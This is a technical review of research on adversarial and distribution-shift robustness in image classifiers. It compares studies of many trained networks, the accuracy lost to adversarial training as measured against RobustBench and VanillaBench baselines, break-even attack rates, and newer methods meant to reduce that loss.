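Developers now often take a network trained on a very large dataset and fine-tune it by continuing its training on a smaller one. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) tracked accuracy and robustness during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned an image transformer using seven methods, some of which update every parameter and others only a few. They produced 231 models and tested them repeatedly during training, using PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255.

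On Caltech-256, accuracy under attack first rose along with clean accuracy, peaking at about 25% after some 400 training steps. It then fell to about 10% while clean accuracy climbed to around 90%. Li and colleagues suggest that the network first adapts its existing general features and later learns fragile features specific to the new task. The decline was much smaller on CIFAR-10, whose classes all appear in the original training data, and steeper on tasks such as distinguishing 200 species of birds.

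Robustness to natural shift changed differently during training. Li and colleagues fine-tuned networks on one style of picture, such as clip art, and tested them on others, such as photographs and sketches. Accuracy on the unfamiliar styles rose with ordinary test accuracy, then levelled off and declined only slightly late in training. Updating all the parameters gave the highest average accuracy on new styles, 73%, compared with 61% for updating only the final layer. But it gave one of the poorer trade-offs between clean accuracy and adversarial robustness.

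A developer who stops fine-tuning when accuracy on new styles is highest may therefore end up with a network well past its peak adversarial robustness. The evidence is indirect because Li and colleagues measured the two kinds of robustness on different datasets, so they never tracked both in the same network. They also didn't use adversarial training or test on corruptions such as noise and fog, where Ford and colleagues had found the clearest link.

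## Correlations across large collections of image classifiers

Training experiments show the effect of changing one thing about a network, but each covers only a few architectures and methods. Researchers can instead collect many trained networks, run the same tests on all of them and see which scores rise together.

Taori and colleagues did this with 204 ImageNet networks, and Miller and colleagues with more than 3,000 models on several datasets. *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues, 2022) fine-tuned over 31,000 networks. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) attacked 706 networks on shifted images. Liu and colleagues compared 55 ImageNet networks in the ARES-Bench benchmark. *Robust NAS under Adversarial Training* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) trained 6,466 small networks that differ only in architecture.

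| Study | Networks | Training | Scores compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taori and colleagues | 204 | 78 standard, 86 with a robustness method, most others with extra data | Effective robustness to synthetic changes and to natural shifts | r from −0.26 to 0.61 |
| Miller and colleagues | Over 3,000 | Many methods and settings | Clean accuracy and accuracy under shift | Nearly a straight line for many shifts |
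| Wenzel and colleagues | Over 31,000 | Ordinary fine-tuning | Errors on clean, corrupted, attacked and naturally shifted images | Attacked error goes with clean error; natural shifts have a factor of their own |
| Li and colleagues | 706 | Nearly all adversarial | Robust accuracy on familiar and on shifted images | R² above 0.9 for most shifts |
| Liu and colleagues | 55 | Standard, pre-trained, self-supervised and adversarial | Accuracy on shifted images with and without adversarial training | Lower on most shifted sets |
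| Wu and colleagues | 6,466 | All adversarial | Clean and robust accuracy | Rank correlation of 0.985 |

These results conflict less than they appear to, because the studies correlate different scores across different kinds of network.

### Synthetic changes and natural shifts

Taori and colleagues tested whether networks that handle synthetic changes unusually well also handle new photographs unusually well. They computed two synthetic scores for each network, its average performance on 38 kinds of corruption and its average performance under four PGD attacks with budgets of at most 2/255 (ℓ∞) or 0.5 (ℓ2). Leaving out the standard models, they correlated each score with effective robustness, the accuracy under shift beyond what clean accuracy predicts, on four natural shifts. Two of these, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust, consist of single frames from videos.

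| Natural shift | r with corruptions | r with attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust | 0.52 | 0.36 |

Even at the highest coefficient, 0.61, a straight line accounts for only 37% of the variation, so robustness to synthetic changes is a poor predictor of robustness on these photographs.

All eight coefficients relate a synthetic change to a natural shift. Because none relates corruptions to attacks, they don't contradict Ford and colleagues' argument about random noise.

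The coefficients also look low next to the near-perfect lines that Miller and colleagues found, but Miller and colleagues did not remove the effect of clean accuracy. Their networks became more accurate on new photographs as they became more accurate on old ones, whether the improvement came from a different architecture, longer training or more data. Varying the share of CIFAR-10 images used for training from 1% to 80% moved a network along the same line. Taori and colleagues subtracted this trend before calculating their correlations.

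Networks showed very little effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Among those more accurate than a ResNet-50, the highest value highlighted was 2.1 points, for a network trained on 11,000 classes. With 10,000 test images, chance alone shifts a measured accuracy of 70% by about half a point. Part of the weak correlation may therefore come from measurement noise and the small differences between networks.

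Adversarial training did have a visible effect on one natural shift. Taori and colleagues tested each video frame together with up to 20 similar neighbouring frames, and counted the network as wrong if it misclassified any of them. Neighbouring frames differ only slightly, so this test resembles an adversarial attack limited to small changes. The adversarially trained networks averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust. But the ResNet-50 versions were still less accurate on the shifted sets than the standard model. Their relative robustness, which is the difference in accuracy between the two, averaged −8.5 and −0.7 points.

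The straight lines have exceptions too, such as Camelyon17, a set of tissue images in which networks look for breast cancer. Miller and colleagues found that networks with 95% accuracy on images from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on images from a new hospital, which stains and photographs its tissue differently.

Gaussian noise is another exception, at least for standard models, whose clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 explained almost none of the variation in their accuracy under noise. For adversarially trained networks, Li and colleagues found an R² of around 0.8. They attribute the difference to noise hurting standard models badly and very unevenly, while adversarial training reduces both the damage and the unevenness.

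### Attacks on networks with no adversarial training

Wenzel and colleagues fine-tuned nine publicly available networks on 36 datasets and tested them on 172 pairs of familiar and shifted data. The shifts included photographs versus sketches, wildlife cameras in new places and satellite images from later years.

They then ran a factor analysis of 16 scores per network, using up to 7,776 of the fine-tuned networks. This method models each score as roughly a weighted sum of a few hidden quantities, called factors. Scores that depend on the same factor tend to rise and fall together. Four factors were enough to describe the 16 scores.

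The first factor covered error on clean images, error on corrupted images and error under attack. The second appeared in nearly every score on naturally shifted data and in no others. The remaining two covered calibration (whether a network's stated confidence matches how often it is right) and a measure of uneven treatment of different groups of images. On this evidence, tests on corrupted or attacked images measure much the same thing as tests on clean images, while tests on naturally shifted data also measure something the others miss.

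Rank correlations led to the same conclusion. Averaged over the tasks, error under natural shift had a correlation of 0.49 with clean error and 0.44 with error on corrupted images. The second correlation fell to 0.01 when Wenzel and colleagues controlled for clean error. Error under attack also added almost no predictive value beyond clean error.

None of the nine starting networks or the fine-tuned ones had undergone adversarial training. The collection contained common architectures, including ResNet-50, DenseNet and Swin, all trained in ordinary ways. The study can therefore show how error under attack varies among networks that nobody tried to protect, but not how deliberately making a network resistant to attack affects its corruption robustness or natural robustness.

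The attacks were also extremely weak, with ℓ2 budgets of 0.001 and 0.02. If colour values run from 0 to 1, the larger budget lets an attacker change one value in the image, and no others, by about 5 of the 255 steps. An image that a network misclassifies after such a small change was probably already close to being misclassified, so it is unsurprising that error on attacked images and error on clean images share a factor.

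Results from a different set of networks suggest that stronger attacks would weaken this connection. Wu and colleagues report figures from Jung and co-workers' earlier benchmark of small CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary training. Clean accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.891 with accuracy under a single-step attack at 8/255, but only 0.322 with accuracy under PGD at the same budget. Standard models classify almost no images correctly under PGD at that strength, so their ranking depends on tiny differences in accuracy.

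Wenzel and colleagues also found that accuracy on shifted data rose clearly with accuracy on familiar data for only some pairs of datasets. In other pairs, networks with nearly identical accuracy on familiar data differed widely on shifted data, or every network failed on the shifted data, or the points showed no pattern. They never saw accuracy on shifted data fall as accuracy on familiar data rose, so choosing the more accurate network was never systematically harmful. The best predictor of accuracy under one natural shift was accuracy under other natural shifts.

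### Attacks on shifted images

Most tests of adversarial robustness attack images that resemble the training data. Li and colleagues attacked corrupted and newly collected images instead. For example, they let an attacker alter a foggy picture within the usual limit and checked whether the network still labelled it correctly. Running AutoAttack on 79 sets of such images per network would have taken too long, so they used an attack about 32 times faster. On images that resemble the training data, the faster attack's results differed from AutoAttack's by 0.16 points on average.

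Robust accuracy fell under distribution shift by an average of 18 points for CIFAR-10 networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks and 27 points for ImageNet networks. On CIFAR-10 the losses were larger in fog (30 points), under reduced contrast (32) and on CIFAR10-R, a set of artistic renditions (38). The losses in fog and low contrast fit the frequency explanation.

The networks mostly kept their ranking on shifted images. For most shifts, robust accuracy on familiar images predicted robust accuracy on shifted ones with an R² above 0.9. The prediction was weaker for noise, fog, contrast, CIFAR10-R and ImageNet-A, and weaker still for several corruptions when Li and colleagues dropped the worst networks from the collection. Developers usually choose among the best networks, so they can rely on the prediction less than the overall R² suggests.

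Even when R² is high, gains may carry over only in part. On ImageNet, ten more points of robust accuracy on familiar images came with only about one more point on foggy ones. Li and colleagues extended their fitted lines to a hypothetical network with 100% robust accuracy on familiar images, and predicted that it would average 66% on shifted CIFAR-10 images and 43% on shifted ImageNet images. No ImageNet network in their published ranking exceeded 60% on familiar images, so the 43% figure extrapolates far beyond the data.

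Individual networks can differ sharply from the trend. One CIFAR-10 network lost 46 points of robust accuracy under Gaussian noise, compared with an average loss of 9. Three other networks trained by the same method didn't have this problem. It was common in networks trained with AutoAugment, even though AutoAugment improves ordinary accuracy on most corruptions.

These results show that adversarially robust networks largely keep that robustness when the data change. But the same benchmark contains strong evidence that good general robustness does not ensure resistance to attacks. Li and colleagues tested CARD-Deck, which held first place in RobustBench's ranking for corruptions, and PLAT, another leading method in that ranking, by Kireev and colleagues. The table compares them with an ordinary adversarially trained network and with the most robust network in the CIFAR-10 ranking.

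| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under shift | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy under shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARD-Deck | 96.5% | 83.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| PLAT | 94.7% | 80.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD adversarial training, ResNet-18 | 83.4% | 64.6% | 49.4% | 30.2% |
| Most robust network | 93.2% | 76.0% | 70.7% | 44.4% |

The two models designed for robustness to corruptions have the highest accuracy under shift and almost no resistance to attack. Kireev and colleagues also used adversarial training for one of them, PLAT, but with perturbations far smaller than the 8/255 used in this test.

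A limited implication holds in the other direction. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so a network's robust accuracy under shift can't exceed its accuracy under shift. For example, a network that scores 44.4% on attacked, shifted images must score at least 44.4% on the same images without an attack. This minimum is too low to be very useful, since the network actually scores 76.0%.

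Resistance to one kind of attack doesn't guarantee resistance to others. Robust accuracy at the perturbation limit used in training predicted robust accuracy at other limits and under other norms, with an R² above 0.7. But for CIFAR-10 networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks, this accuracy had almost no relation to resistance against an attack that shifts pixels or one that limits how different the image looks to a person.

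### One architecture trained in two ways

The comparison that matters most to a developer is between the same architecture with and without adversarial training. Liu and colleagues make this comparison for 11 ImageNet architectures, with an ℓ∞ training budget of 4/255. The table shows the results for ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network, which processes an image through small sliding filters, and Swin-B, an image transformer. ImageNet-V contains objects seen from viewpoints that were selected with an attack method because they confuse networks. The ImageNet-C row gives 100 minus the mean corruption error, so higher is better in every row.

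| Test set | ConvNeXt-B, standard | ConvNeXt-B, adversarial | Swin-B, standard | Swin-B, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 83.8 | 77.1 | 83.4 | 76.8 |
| ObjectNet | 26.3 | 16.5 | 25.5 | 15.5 |
| ImageNet-A | 36.6 | 12.2 | 35.8 | 13.1 |
| ImageNet-V | 19.9 | 11.5 | 20.2 | 11.8 |
| ImageNet-C | 53.2 | 38.8 | 45.6 | 39.3 |
| ImageNet-R | 51.3 | 56.8 | 46.6 | 53.5 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 38.2 | 43.6 | 32.4 | 39.3 |
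| Stylized ImageNet | 21.5 | 23.6 | 17.9 | 22.7 |

Under AutoAttack at 4/255, the adversarially trained versions scored 56.8% and 57.3%. Adversarial training improved both on three of the seven shifted sets, all made up of pictures in an unusual style, and made both worse on the other four, which cover unusual viewpoints, hard photographs and corruptions. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that adversarial training makes a network rely more on shape than on texture. A sketch of a dog keeps the dog's shape, but shape is less useful for recognizing a dog that is upside down.

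The pattern holds fairly well across the collection. In ten of the 11 architectures, accuracy fell on more shifted sets than it rose on. It fell on ObjectNet and ImageNet-V in all 11, and rose on Stylized ImageNet in all 11. Taori and colleagues had also found a gain on artistic renditions, where one adversarially trained network beat its standard counterpart by 5.7 points. The overall result therefore depends on which tests a benchmark includes, as it does with corruptions.

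The exception among the 11 is ViT-B, an earlier image transformer. Its ImageNet-C score rose from 34.3 to 36.6, and its ImageNet-R accuracy from 32.8% to 50.7%. Transformers of this type have few built-in assumptions about images and learn poorly from ImageNet alone. Liu and colleagues suspect that the adversarial examples compensated for this by serving as extra training data. The standard ViT-B was only 75.8% accurate on clean images, so it had more room to improve.

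Some of the losses may follow from lower clean accuracy alone. The line that Recht and colleagues fitted for ImageNetV2 predicts 72.8% for the standard ConvNeXt-B and 65.4% for the adversarially trained one. The actual scores were 73.7% and 64.9%, so the lower clean accuracy predicts most of the drop. The drop on ImageNet-A is large, but Taori and colleagues found that accuracy on that set rises very steeply with clean accuracy once a network is better than a ResNet-50. Losing 6.7 points of clean accuracy would therefore greatly reduce accuracy on ImageNet-A, whatever caused the loss.

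### How a correlation can reverse

Comparisons within an architecture and comparisons between architectures can have opposite results. In an invented example, a researcher gives each of three architectures, A, B and C, either light or heavy adversarial training.

| Architecture | Adversarial training | Accuracy on corrupted images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Light | 50% | 20% |
| A | Heavy | 46% | 26% |
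| B | Light | 60% | 32% |
| B | Heavy | 56% | 38% |
| C | Light | 70% | 44% |
| C | Heavy | 66% | 50% |

For every architecture, moving from light to heavy training raises robust accuracy by six points but lowers accuracy on corrupted images by four. Across all six networks, however, the correlation between the two scores is 0.86, and on the fitted line, six more points of robust accuracy corresponds to about four more points on corrupted images. Someone who saw only a scatter plot would therefore conclude that the two kinds of robustness improve together.

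The plot correctly shows that C is a better architecture than A on both tests, and the differences between architectures are larger than the effect of the training. Statisticians call a reversal like this Simpson's paradox. The differences between A, B and C matter when choosing an architecture, and those within each when choosing a training method.

The mixture of networks can also greatly weaken a correlation. Suppose the effect of heavy training were three times as large, adding 18 points of robust accuracy and removing 12 points of accuracy on corrupted images, with each architecture's averages unchanged. The correlation across the six networks would drop from 0.86 to 0.19, even though the architectures would still rank in the same order.

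The reversal occurs in real collections of classifiers. Across the 12 networks that Liu and colleagues trained adversarially, the correlation between accuracy under AutoAttack and ImageNet-C score is 0.97, calculated from their published figures. The weakest, a ResNet-50, scored 34.1% under attack and 15.3 on ImageNet-C, while a Swin-L scored 62.3% and 43.4. The Swin-L had no standard version for comparison, but in ten of the other 11 architectures, adversarial training lowered the ImageNet-C score.

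Wu and colleagues compared architectures under the same adversarial training, at 8/255, so differences in accuracy couldn't come from the training method. Their networks consist of repeated blocks, and each block has six connections that can each take one of five forms. That gives 15,625 combinations, of which 6,466 are truly different. Across these networks, clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD had a rank correlation of 0.985 on CIFAR-10.

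This correlation is consistent with the trade-off between accuracy and robustness, which concerns changes in how one network learns. When the training is fixed, more accurate architectures also tend to be more robust. The correlation was weaker among the top architectures, and the high overall coefficient is partly due to the many poor ones.

Architectures with higher clean accuracy after ordinary training also tended to have higher PGD accuracy after adversarial training, with a rank correlation of 0.970. PGD accuracy after ordinary training was a much weaker predictor, with a rank correlation of 0.382, so testing ordinarily trained models for robustness is a poor way to choose an architecture for adversarial training.

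The mixing effect probably also explains why Li and colleagues found no clear relation on CIFAR-10 between clean accuracy and robust accuracy under shift. They attribute this to the networks they trained themselves, many of which were accurate but fragile. They trained some of these using TRADES with a low weight on robustness, which favours clean accuracy. Across the 20 published CIFAR-10 networks whose ℓ∞ results they list, the two scores have a correlation of 0.85. The published networks differ mostly in quality, because their developers all sought high robust accuracy, often with larger networks and more data. Adding networks that balance clean and robust accuracy differently hides that trend.

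Wenzel and colleagues calculated each correlation separately for each pair of datasets and then averaged the correlations. Some of their datasets are easy and others hard, so pooling all the results would produce a correlation between scores even if there were none within any one dataset.

### Correlation and cause

A correlation doesn't show what caused it, even within a well-chosen group of networks. Among Liu and colleagues' 12 adversarially trained networks, clean accuracy has a correlation of 0.99 with robust accuracy and 0.95 with the ImageNet-C score. Whatever makes a network good at recognising objects could therefore account for most of the correlation between robust accuracy and the ImageNet-C score.

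Better training recipes are one such shared cause. Liu and colleagues added Mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels, to the adversarial training of a Swin-S. Robust accuracy rose from 49.7% to 54.9% and clean accuracy from 74.5% to 76.4%. If newer networks tend to use Mixup and older ones don't, robustness and accuracy will rise together across a collection that contains both. The newer networks also tend to have better architectures and more training data, and these influences are hard to separate by studying finished networks.

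Adjusting statistically for clean accuracy helps only partly. Adversarial training changes clean accuracy, so the adjustment also removes part of the effect of adversarial training.

Taori and colleagues found that accuracy on brightened or blurred images predicted robustness to new datasets better than most other synthetic tests did. But networks trained on brightened or blurred images had no substantial effective robustness on new datasets, which suggests that the relation is not causal.

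## How much accuracy robust image classifiers give up

One of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks labels 93.6% of clean images correctly. That is 5.9 percentage points below the best standard model on record, but only 1.7 points below a standard model with a related architecture. Published estimates of the accuracy lost to robustness differ largely because they use different baselines.

### An early comparison of standard models

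Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, examined whether ImageNet networks had become more fragile as they became more accurate. They tested 18 standard models, including AlexNet from 2012 (56.9% accurate) and NASNet from 2017 (82.7%). For each network, they took the images it classified correctly from a set of 1,000 and searched for the smallest change that would produce a particular wrong answer. Using six of the networks, they fitted a formula for the average ℓ∞ size of this change:

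$$\text{size} = 0.062 + 0.029\,\ln(\text{clean error rate})$$

For AlexNet's error rate of 43.1%, the formula gives a necessary change of 0.038, or about 10 of the 255 colour steps. For NASNet's 17.3%, it gives 0.011, or about 3 steps. Each halving of the error rate shrinks the necessary change by 0.02.

The six networks were those that no other network beat on both accuracy and robustness. Selecting networks this way guarantees that robustness falls as accuracy rises, because a network that was better on both counts would have excluded any it beat. The useful finding is that none of the accurate networks was as hard to fool as AlexNet. Low accuracy didn't bring robustness either, since a small MobileNet with 59.1% accuracy was among the easiest to fool. The attacks also succeeded almost every time on all 18 networks, so the study compares how fragile the networks are and can't show how much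 accuracy they would lose with a working defence.

### What the RobustBench leaderboard leaves out

RobustBench lists each attack-resistant network's architecture, clean accuracy and robust accuracy under AutoAttack, along with any lower robust accuracy found using another attack. It also notes any extra training data. Croce and colleagues exclude networks that behave randomly or have zero gradients, as well as defences that solve an optimisation problem for each image.

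The RobustBench leaderboard gives almost no information about standard models. Its list for CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attacks has just one, a convolutional network called WideResNet-28-10 (the numbers give its depth and width), with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. The list for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, has none.

Even with the same architecture, the measured loss in accuracy depends on where the baseline comes from. The most robust WideResNet-28-10 on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard has a clean accuracy of 92.16% and a robust accuracy of 67.73%. Its clean accuracy is 2.6 points below that of the leaderboard's standard model and 3.8 points below the 96.0% that Bunzel takes from published results for the same architecture. The 2.6 points probably understate the loss from adversarial training, because the robust network was also trained on 20 million generated images and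 the standard model was not.

### Measuring the loss for 186 networks

Bunzel's VanillaBench, from July 2026, adds standard baselines for 186 networks on four RobustBench lists. Most baselines come from Papers with Code, a site that ranks published results. They include the best standard model, the median one and the best one available in the year the robust network appeared. Bunzel also looked up the clean accuracy of a standard model with the same architecture, or with a related one if no figure existed. The table shows how many percentage points the robust networks fall below these baselines on average.

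| Dataset and attack budget | Networks | Best standard model | Median standard model | Same or related architecture | Same architecture only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | −12.0 | −11.4 | −7.6 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | −7.7 | −7.1 | −3.5 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | −29.5 | −24.3 | −17.5 | −14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | −17.9 | −9.5 | −8.5 | −8.5 |

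The accuracy gap to the best standard model matters to a developer who can use any network, but it includes differences unrelated to robustness, such as a newer architecture or more pre-training. On ImageNet, these account for about half of the gap, which shrinks from 17.9 to 8.5 points when both models have the same architecture. Comparing models within an architecture therefore gives a better estimate of the accuracy lost to adversarial training itself. Matching models by year changes the gap to the best model by only about 0.1 points, because standard models set their record results in 2022 or earlier.

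The accuracy loss is smallest for the tighter ℓ2 budget and largest on CIFAR-100, which has a tenth as many training images per class as CIFAR-10. This fits the theory that part of the loss comes from too few training examples, though CIFAR-100 is also harder in other ways.

The ten most robust networks on each list lose less accuracy than the average network on that list:

| Dataset and attack budget | Mean clean accuracy of the ten | Gap to best standard model | Gap to median standard model |
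|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.7% | −5.9 | −5.1 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 93.8% | −5.7 | −4.9 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 74.9% | −21.2 | −15.1 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 77.9% | −13.1 | −4.6 |

Making a given network more robust can still lower its accuracy. As in other large collections, the networks differ in overall quality, and many of the leaders are larger or learned from generated images. Such improvements have narrowed the accuracy gap between robust and standard networks. In 2019, the average new robust network for ImageNet was 25.0 points less accurate than the best standard model of the time. By 2024, the difference was 13.7 points.

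### Problems with the baselines

Of the 184 architecture comparisons, 94 use a related architecture instead of the same one, all on the CIFAR datasets. Using related architectures makes little difference to the averages on CIFAR-10, but seems to have introduced an error on CIFAR-100.

The most robust CIFAR-100 network in VanillaBench, a WideResNet-70-16, has a clean accuracy of 75.13%. Bunzel puts this 20.21 points below a related standard model, which implies a baseline of 95.34%. Bunzel gives the same figure for a WideResNet-40-8 on CIFAR-10, the easier dataset. The CIFAR-100 baseline for a WideResNet-28-10 is only 80.75%, which would reduce the loss to 5.6 points. The average gap of 17.5 points is therefore probably too large. The 14.0-point gap from exact matches is more trustworthy, although it covers only ten networks.

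On ImageNet every match is exact, but Bunzel chose standard models trained with their original recipes, which makes the accuracy loss look smaller than it would against standard models trained with later, improved recipes. One robust network even beats its baseline by 0.39 points.

Bunzel also tried to separate standard models that used extra training data from those that didn't. The best model is the same in both groups on every dataset. On ImageNet it is CoCa, which was trained on a huge collection of captioned images, so the group without extra data includes at least one model that used it.

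The 98 networks on the main CIFAR-10 list include four with robust accuracies below 2%. These four gave up some clean accuracy and gained almost no robustness, but they have little effect on the averages. The robust networks all date from 2018 to 2024, so newer methods are missing. Some figure captions contradict the tables. According to one, no robust CIFAR-10 network exceeds 64% clean accuracy, but the mean clean accuracy in the tables is 87.5%, which agrees with the leaderboard.

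### When the loss is worth accepting

Whether a robust network is the better choice depends on how often attacks occur and how harmful each kind of error is. One robust CIFAR-10 network has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, whereas a standard model with 99.5% clean accuracy fails under every attack.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 inputs are attacked. The robust network gets about 842 of the 900 clean inputs right and 75 of the attacked ones, for a total of 918 (the two parts are rounded). The standard model gets about 896 clean inputs right and none of the attacked ones, so the robust network does better. If only 10 inputs are attacked, the standard model does better, with 985 right compared with 934 for the robust network.

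More generally, let g be the difference in clean accuracy and r the robust network's accuracy under attack. Let k be the cost of an error on an attacked input divided by the cost of an error on a clean one. The robust network has the lower total cost when the share of attacked inputs, a, satisfies

$$k\,a\,r > (1-a)\,g, \qquad\text{or}\qquad a > \frac{g}{g + k\,r}.$$

The left side of the first inequality is the cost the robust network avoids on attacked inputs, and the right side is the extra cost of its errors on clean ones. With equal error costs, k = 1 and the break-even point is 5.9/(5.9 + 75.28), or about 7.3%. The next table shows how the break-even point changes with the error costs and the baseline. The 95.34% baseline is the WideResNet-40-8, which is a relevant comparison if the developer can't switch to a very different architecture.

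| Cost of an error under attack, relative to a clean error | Break-even share, 99.5% baseline | Break-even share, 95.34% baseline |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 43.9% | 18.8% |
| Equal | 7.3% | 2.3% |
| 10 times | 0.78% | 0.23% |
| 100 times | 0.078% | 0.023% |

A robust network can be worth its lower accuracy in a face-recognition lock, even if fewer than one input in a thousand is an attack, because opening for an intruder may do far more harm than turning away the owner once. The lower accuracy is harder to justify in a photo app, where mislabeling a picture that someone has tampered with may do almost no harm.

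The break-even point also depends on each network's accuracy under attack. A stronger attack has reduced the robust network's accuracy from 75.28% to 73.10%, which raises the break-even point only to 7.5%. The network is now second on the leaderboard, behind one with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. The assumption that the standard model scores zero under attack matters more. It is realistic against an attacker who knows the network completely, but less capable attackers may often fail. If the standard model withstood half of all attacks, the break-even point would rise to 18.9%.

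The current rate of attacks may be a poor guide, because people have more reason to attack a system once they learn that attacks on it work. Both networks may also fail if attackers make changes larger than the budget.

On ImageNet, the most robust network in VanillaBench has 78.80% clean accuracy and 62.12% robust accuracy, while the best standard model has 91.0% clean accuracy. If errors on attacked and unattacked inputs are equally harmful, the two models break even when 16.4% of inputs are attacked. Unattacked inputs in practice may also differ from the test images, which changes the loss in clean accuracy, g. Liu and colleagues found that this loss can be larger for objects in unusual positions and can become a gain for artistic renditions.

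### Methods that aim to reduce the loss

TRADES lets a developer choose a balance between clean and robust accuracy. Several newer methods aim to improve one without a matching loss in the other. *MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) combines a robust network with a standard one. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) adds classes for attacked images that are hard to classify. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) weakens the attack on some training images.

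| Method | Dataset | Baseline | Clean accuracy, baseline → method | Robust accuracy, baseline → method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixedNUTS | CIFAR-100 | Best single robust network | 75.2% → 83.1% | 42.7% → 41.8% |
| Extra classes | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, plain adversarial training | 82.9% → 88.8% | 46.7% → 58.6%, later 29.5% |
| Robust Alignment | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, plain adversarial training | 82.9% → 83.7% | 46.7% → 47.9% |

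MixedNUTS relies on the tendency of robust networks to be much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. Standard models are often extremely confident in the wrong answers that attacks produce, so Bai and colleagues ignore the standard model's confidence and give its predicted class a probability of 1. They then take a weighted average of the two networks' probabilities, with a weight α for the robust network. The robust network's prediction replaces the standard model's only when the robust network gives its own class a probability more than (1 − α)/α higher than it gives the standard model's class.

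Suppose α is 0.6, so the robust network's margin must exceed 0.67 to override the standard model. An attacker makes the standard model label a frog "truck". The robust network gives "frog" a probability of 0.85 and "truck" 0.05, a margin of 0.80, so the mixture outputs "frog". On a clean picture of a cat, the robust network incorrectly gives "dog" 0.50 and "cat" 0.30. This margin is only 0.20, so the mixture keeps the standard model's correct label. If α were below 0.5, the required margin would exceed 1 and the robust network could never override the standard model.

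MixedNUTS also transforms the robust network's output scores before averaging, to widen the difference between confident and less confident answers. The transformation has only three adjustable parameters. Neither network needs further training, but both must run on every image.

Bai and colleagues tested the mixture with attacks adapted to it. On CIFAR-100, its clean accuracy is 7.86 points higher than that of the best single robust network, and its robust accuracy is 0.87 points lower. If errors on clean and attacked images were equally bad, the single network would be the better choice only if more than 90% of inputs were attacked. But the mixture is 13.0 points less accurate on clean images than the best standard model. On CIFAR-10, the mixture has 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy.

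Bunzel credits MixedNUTS with the smallest accuracy loss on the main CIFAR-10 list, 4.27 points. But that figure is based on the 95.23% clean accuracy of adaptive smoothing, an earlier method for mixing two networks. Adaptive smoothing uses an additional trained network to set the balance between the two, and its robust accuracy is lower than that of MixedNUTS, at 68.06%.

Networks trained in several different ways misclassify some of the same attacked images. Wang, Liu and colleagues suggest that forcing a network to put these images in the same class as clean ones lowers its accuracy on clean images. Their extra-class method therefore doubles the number of classes, adding "dummy frog" alongside "frog", for example. In training, clean frogs belong mainly to "frog" and attacked frogs mainly to "dummy frog", each with some weight on the other class. In use, the system reports either answer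 as "frog".

This appeared to improve both clean and robust accuracy by a wide margin. But Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, found that AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of this kind of defence. They measured a robust accuracy of 29.52%, compared with 58.61% under AutoAttack. The method therefore gains 5.9 points of clean accuracy over plain adversarial training but loses about 17 points of robust accuracy. If all errors count equally, plain adversarial training is better once about a quarter of inputs are attacked.

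Some training images that a network classifies correctly lie so near the decision boundary that an attacker can make the network misclassify them with a tenth of the usual perturbation budget. Wang, Ye and colleagues found that weakening the training attack on these images hardly changed robust accuracy, and that a small attack gave better clean accuracy than a full one. Weakening the attack on the other images greatly reduced robustness. Their Robust Alignment method therefore uses a smaller budget for the images near the boundary and the full budget for the rest.

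The method also adds a term to the loss. For each training image, it makes two altered copies, for example by cropping, attacks both and blends the attacked copies. The added term penalizes differences between the network's output for this blend and the same blend of its outputs for the two copies before the attack. This is meant to make the output change gradually as the image changes, without crossing into another class.

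Robust Alignment raises clean accuracy by only 0.8 points and robust accuracy by only 1.2 points over plain adversarial training. Compared with the strongest of the four baselines that Wang, Ye and colleagues trained themselves, both gains are below 0.3 points, about the size of the variation between training runs. Adding Robust Alignment to a stronger existing method raised clean accuracy from 82.09% to 82.76% and robust accuracy from 50.72% to 51.65%. A standard ResNet-18 scores 93.02% in Bunzel's data, so Robust Alignment recovers less than a tenth of the clean accuracy that plain adversarial training loses.

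### Newer results outside the leaderboard

As of April 2026, the RobustBench lists for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 under ℓ∞ attacks had no entries from 2025 or 2026. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 conference paper by Wu, Song and colleagues, reports better results than the top entries on those lists. The largest image transformer in the paper has 95.76% clean and 74.97% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its clean accuracy is 3.7 points below that of the best standard model, a smaller loss than for any network on the main CIFAR-10 list in VanillaBench. If all errors count equally, the break-even point falls from 7.3% to 4.8%.

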